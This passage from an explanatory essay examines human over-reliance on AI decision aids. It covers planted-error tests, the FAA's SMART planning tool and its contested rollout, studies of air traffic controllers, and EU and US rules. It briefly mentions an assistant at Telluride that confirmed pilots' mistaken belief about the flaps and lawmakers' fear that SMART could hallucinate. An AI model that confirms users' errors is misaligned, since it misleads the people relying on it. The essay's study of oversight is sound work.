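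Suppose an employer plants 500 errors a year in 25,000 answers, staff accept half of them, and the software fails to withdraw one accepted error in 1,000. A planted error would affect real work about once every four years. If staff also accepted half of the assistant's own errors, about 60 of those would get through every year. The added risk is comparatively small, but the employer would have created it deliberately, so an expert should approve every planted error in advance and exclude any that could cause serious harm. The software should also stop planting errors during an emergency, so researchers still need simulators to study reliance under pressure.

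If researchers write the planted answers by hand, staff may recognise the style, much as screeners recognise a badly placed gun in an X-ray image. Researchers could instead have the assistant write the wrong answers, then check whether staff can pick them out from a mixed set. Researchers should also plant several kinds of error, including omissions, because practice at spotting wrong doses may not help staff notice a missing allergy warning.

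### Staff trust, workload and fair scores

Staff may reasonably object to an employer that deliberately misleads them. Managers could agree on the programme with staff beforehand and reveal every planted error soon after the decision. The screeners in Buser's study knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance. Knowing about the tests may make people more careful, which would distort a short study but benefit a permanent programme.

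Planted errors could also make staff reject good advice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which short bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. An employer should therefore measure under-reliance too. Buser and colleagues could not measure the equivalent for each screener, because the airport's system did not record individual false alarms.

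People may also become less careful once they know that a case is not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe when the software reports that it inserted nothing. An operator who doubts a language model's answer could make the same mistake after learning that the answer was not planted, so the software should not reveal this until the operator has checked the answer.

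Another objection is that planted errors add work. If each of 50 planted errors takes two minutes to deal with, they add 100 minutes over 2,500 decisions. That is less than three seconds per decision, a modest amount of time for measuring reliance. If the aim is to catch more errors, adding a second person may be a better use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

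Scoring individuals fairly is harder. Buser and colleagues' screeners needed, on average, 214 planted images for their individual scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. An operator who receives 20 answers a day, one in 50 of them with a planted error, would see two planted errors a week and need more than two years to see 214. A team of 20 would see 200 in five weeks, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points if that rate is around 80%.

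Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn the planted images instead of improving their search. Giving managers only the team's results would avoid this, and each operator could still review the errors they missed in private.

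## Air traffic control and what aviation rules ask for

In September 2026, air traffic controllers in the United States began to receive advice from an AI planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The tool belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs American air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. Nobody seems to have published a test of what controllers do when SMART is wrong, although airports have tested X-ray screeners with planted threats for more than 20 years.

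### What SMART predicts and suggests

On June 22, 2026, the FAA chose the software company Air Space Intelligence to supply two connected systems, as it announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The contract lasts 12 years and is worth $875 million, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

- Flow Management Data and Services estimates current and future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions. Managers at the FAA's national command center will use it to adjust schedules and routes.
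- SMART works within that system. It predicts where there will be more flights than an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle, and recommends routes and departure times that would avoid the problem.

Most of this advice concerns flights that have not yet taken off. Daleo's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported before the launch that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead, starting with airspace above 24,000 feet. Some warnings would come much closer to the event. In AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says controllers would learn of a conflict between two flights up to two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes.

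The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. If thunderstorms were likely to block some of the routes into Washington at 5 p.m., SMART might recommend sending six flights north of the storms and delaying two others. FAA specialists check the recommendation and pass it to the local facilities, where controllers can accept or refuse it. Controllers also remain responsible for separation (keeping aircraft a safe distance apart).

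No public source shows that any part of SMART uses an LLM. The FAA's documents refer to "AI" and "predictive modeling", and *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) refers to "predictive analytics". All of these terms can also describe forecasting software that has no LLM. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that some members of Congress worry SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". People usually use "hallucinate" about LLMs, but the members did not identify one in the system. SMART, like the AIR-DA cockpit assistant, is therefore best treated as a decision aid of an unspecified kind.

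### A short trial and a national rollout

The FAA introduced SMART at Washington's three main airports on September 21. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen House Democrats said they had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the country's en route control centers on November 10, 50 days after introducing it.

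By then SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to FAA figures in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). That total, fewer than four flights a day, leaves out any recommendations that specialists or controllers rejected, so it can't show how often SMART was wrong or how often people noticed. Even if all 180 new routes were sound, the true share of unsound ones could be nearly 2%.

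The FAA's main assurance, which Duffy gave at the launch, is that a human will always manage the airspace and SMART will only provide better information. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford expects the new systems to reduce controllers' workload. The chief executives of Delta and American Airlines have backed SMART, although airlines had warned that an abrupt change could cause unnecessary cancellations.

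BigGo Finance reports that the controllers' union complains the FAA did not consult it on the tool's design, testing or introduction. Consultation matters for reliance because controllers know which forecasts tend to be wrong at their own facility and which of their colleagues' habits a new tool might disturb. The House Democrats had also heard that some front-line staff learned of SMART only days before the launch, or not at all.

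In their letter of October 9, the legislators asked the FAA to pause SMART. They cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review as evidence that people over-rely on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. American controllers are often overworked, and the Transportation Trades Department's *Congress & Administration Must Speed ATC Hiring & Fund Modernization Efforts* (July 2025) put the shortage at about 3,600 fully certified controllers.

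Answers to several of the legislators' questions would help measure reliance. The legislators asked how much weight controllers should give SMART's recommendations, whether controllers can override a recommendation that their facility's managers have already accepted, and whether anyone records these overrides. As in the Nairobi clinics, a log of overrides would show which recommendations people followed, but not whether those recommendations were right.

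According to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, one of the letter's leaders, Don Beyer, had already said that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries. But Ryan reports that a group of 24 House Democrats wrote on November 24 that they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They also asked what would happen if the software failed.

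Their letter mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on November 13, three days after the expansion. The halt is poor evidence against SMART. The FAA attributes it to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

### How a planning tool can create reliance

A controller who ignores SMART can still keep two aircraft apart, so one wrong recommendation is unlikely to cause a collision by itself. But planners who trust SMART's forecasts may schedule more traffic for her to handle, and she then depends on those forecasts even if she never sees them.

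Suppose a team of controllers can safely handle 18 aircraft at once in its airspace. Forecasts are imperfect, so planners leave some room for error. In the table, the actual number of aircraft follows a bell curve centered on the planned number, and the typical error is the curve's standard deviation.

| Forecast | Aircraft planned | Typical error | Chance of exceeding 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 12 | 3 aircraft | 2.3% |
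| New tool on an ordinary day | 15 | 1.5 aircraft | 2.3% |
| New tool on a day when it is no better than the existing method | 15 | 3 aircraft | 16% |

The new tool lets planners schedule a quarter more traffic with no extra risk on an ordinary day. On a day with unusual weather, its forecasts are less accurate, and controllers are seven times as likely to have too many aircraft as they were under the old plan. When the aircraft arrive, the controllers have no advice to reject. Only the planners could have over-relied on the tool, and only if they could have known that the forecast was doubtful that day.

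Staffing could come to depend on forecasts in the same way. If managers schedule fewer controllers for an afternoon that SMART expects to be quiet, a wrong forecast leaves too few on duty. The FAA presents SMART as a tool for planning flights rather than shifts. But *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes an FAA statement that SMART's data include "controller staffing metrics". An agency short of controllers also has a strong reason to schedule fewer wherever a forecast seems to allow it.

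Controllers might also lose practice. If a controller normally resolves 20 conflicts in a shift and planners start to prevent 15 of them hours ahead, she resolves only five. Her work is easier and probably safer while SMART is running. When it fails, she may face all 20 again, in traffic that planners scheduled assuming SMART would be available. Casner's pilots had trouble navigating without the flight computer, which is a reason to test controllers without SMART before it fails.

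Specialists may also check recommendations less carefully because they know local controllers can refuse a bad one, and controllers may do the same because they know specialists have already approved it. Stein warns of a similar problem in teams of safety reviewers.

One advantage of studying forecasts is that the FAA can compare SMART's predictions with actual traffic within hours. But when managers act on a correct forecast, they can make it look wrong. If SMART correctly predicts 20 aircraft and managers reroute five, only 15 arrive. The fairest test would use forecasts that nobody acted on, such as those from a period when SMART ran with its output hidden from planners.

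### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers sometimes reject a computer's recommendation even when it matches their own past solution. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested 16 professional controllers in a series of simulations. A decision aid suggested how to resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other.

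The researchers varied how complex the traffic was and whether the suggestion matched the controller's own way of solving the conflict. To produce matching suggestions, they recorded each controller's own solutions and later presented them back to that controller as the computer's. Controllers accepted matching suggestions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed the solutions came from automation.

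This looks like under-reliance, but there are other possible explanations. Westin and colleagues investigated three of these in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up study with 14 controllers.

- Controllers may be inconsistent, so that they would not choose the same solution again even without an aid.
- They may be biased against advice because it comes from a machine.
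- The display may not make clear why a solution works.

The first explanation matters most for interpreting a rejection rate. Suppose a controller picks the same solution to a recurring conflict 80% of the time, and rejects any suggestion that differs from her choice that day. She would reject her own earlier solution 20% of the time without any distrust of computers. If she actually rejected it 30% of the time, only the extra 10 percentage points could be due to the machine or its display.

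In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) studied how consistently controllers solve conflicts between aircraft. Experienced controllers and trainees repeatedly handled the same traffic, and the researchers compared how they solved one conflict built into it. How consistent a controller appears depends on what counts as the same solution. A controller who turns an aircraft 10 degrees left one day and 20 degrees left the next is consistent in direction but not in angle.

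Rejecting a sound suggestion may also do little harm in air traffic control, because a conflict usually has several safe solutions. A controller who turns a different aircraft from the one suggested might delay a flight by a minute or two. The harm would be greater if she rejected a warning about a conflict she had not noticed.

A more worrying implication is that controllers judge advice partly by whether it resembles what they would have done. That is sensible when their own judgement is good. But suppose a controller habitually turns the second of two aircraft to the right, and a military exercise has closed the airspace on that side. An aid that had learned her habit would recommend a right turn, the mistake she was most likely to accept. The assistant at Telluride similarly confirmed what pilots already believed about the flaps. If she accepted the advice quickly, it could mean that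 she recognised a good solution or that she saw no reason to check it.

*Strategic Conformance* (2017), Westin's doctoral thesis, developed the idea of adapting decision aids to individual controllers. The experiments measured acceptance and were not designed to measure over-reliance. Such aids might make controllers less reluctant to use good advice, but developers should also test them with planted errors. No published study seems to have measured how often working controllers follow wrong advice from an LLM.

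### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning over-reliance by name. Article 14 requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

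This requires awareness and certain design features, but it does not require a developer to find out how often people follow wrong output. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but that does not oblige the developer to find this out either.

Article 14 of the Act applies to most of aviation only indirectly. The Act leaves civil aviation to its own safety legislation, but requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI used as a safety component. The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. These dates matter less for cockpits and control centres than the date when the aviation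 rules themselves change.

Even then, the rules might not cover a planning tool. A European equivalent of SMART would count as a safety component only if its failure could endanger people. A developer could argue that it couldn't, because controllers still separate the aircraft. The example of the overloaded team suggests that a regulator should check how much traffic the planners schedule based on the forecasts before accepting this argument.

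The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (Level 2). The human-factors objectives deal with explanations, teamwork, the interface, and how people manage errors and failures. For example, explanations should come at a time and in a form that suit the user's task. Developers should also assess whether users might lose skills, and plan training to prevent it.

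These objectives could reduce over-reliance, but a developer can meet them without measuring it. The experiments on wording suggest that requiring explanations could even increase over-reliance.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for turning this guidance into formal specifications. The proposal covers assistance and teamwork systems built with supervised or unsupervised machine learning, which means they learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Developers usually refine LLMs with other methods too, so it is unclear how well the specifications would suit an LLM assistant.

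### What American rules require

The clearest American requirement for SMART applies to government agencies in general. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. According to the legislators' letter, an agency must test a high-impact system before using it, get an independent review of its impact assessment, and train the system's operators sufficiently. The agency can waive a requirement or decide that a system is not high-impact, but it must give its reasons in writing.

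The legislators asked the FAA whether it considers SMART high-impact. As with the European rules, the answer could depend on whether a planning tool is part of traffic control. Even if the memorandum applies, an agency could thoroughly test the forecasts' accuracy without testing how people respond to a wrong forecast.

An older rule is more useful for cockpits. American and European standards for large aircraft require installed equipment to help crews manage the errors that can reasonably be expected when they use it. A manufacturer that built an LLM into an airliner would have to consider what happens when a pilot accepts a wrong answer. But the rule applies only to installed equipment, and several of the assistants researchers have tested with pilots ran on tablets.

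The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out broader principles, such as not describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not prescribe a test of over-reliance.

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Awareness of over-reliance, and the ability to override or stop the system | Awareness and design features |
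| EASA's guidance and 2025 proposal | Explanations, teamwork, errors, failures and loss of skills | Design features and training |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Testing before use, an impact assessment and operator training | System testing and training |
| Standards for installed cockpit equipment | Helping crews manage errors | Design features |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for assuring the safety of AI | No specific demand on over-reliance |

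None of these rules requires measuring the rate of over-reliance. The false engine-fire test suggests that requiring awareness is the weakest demand, and even the best training only partly protected Skitka's students.

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for equipment, such as requiring that a failure that would destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit for over-reliance would be premature, because the measured rate depends on the aid, the crew and how hard the planted errors are to spot. Developers could also meet the limit by planting easy errors. Regulators could start by requiring developers to plant errors chosen by independent experts and report how many the crews catch. Nuclear regulators already have simulator trials, described in NUREG-0711, that would suit such tests.
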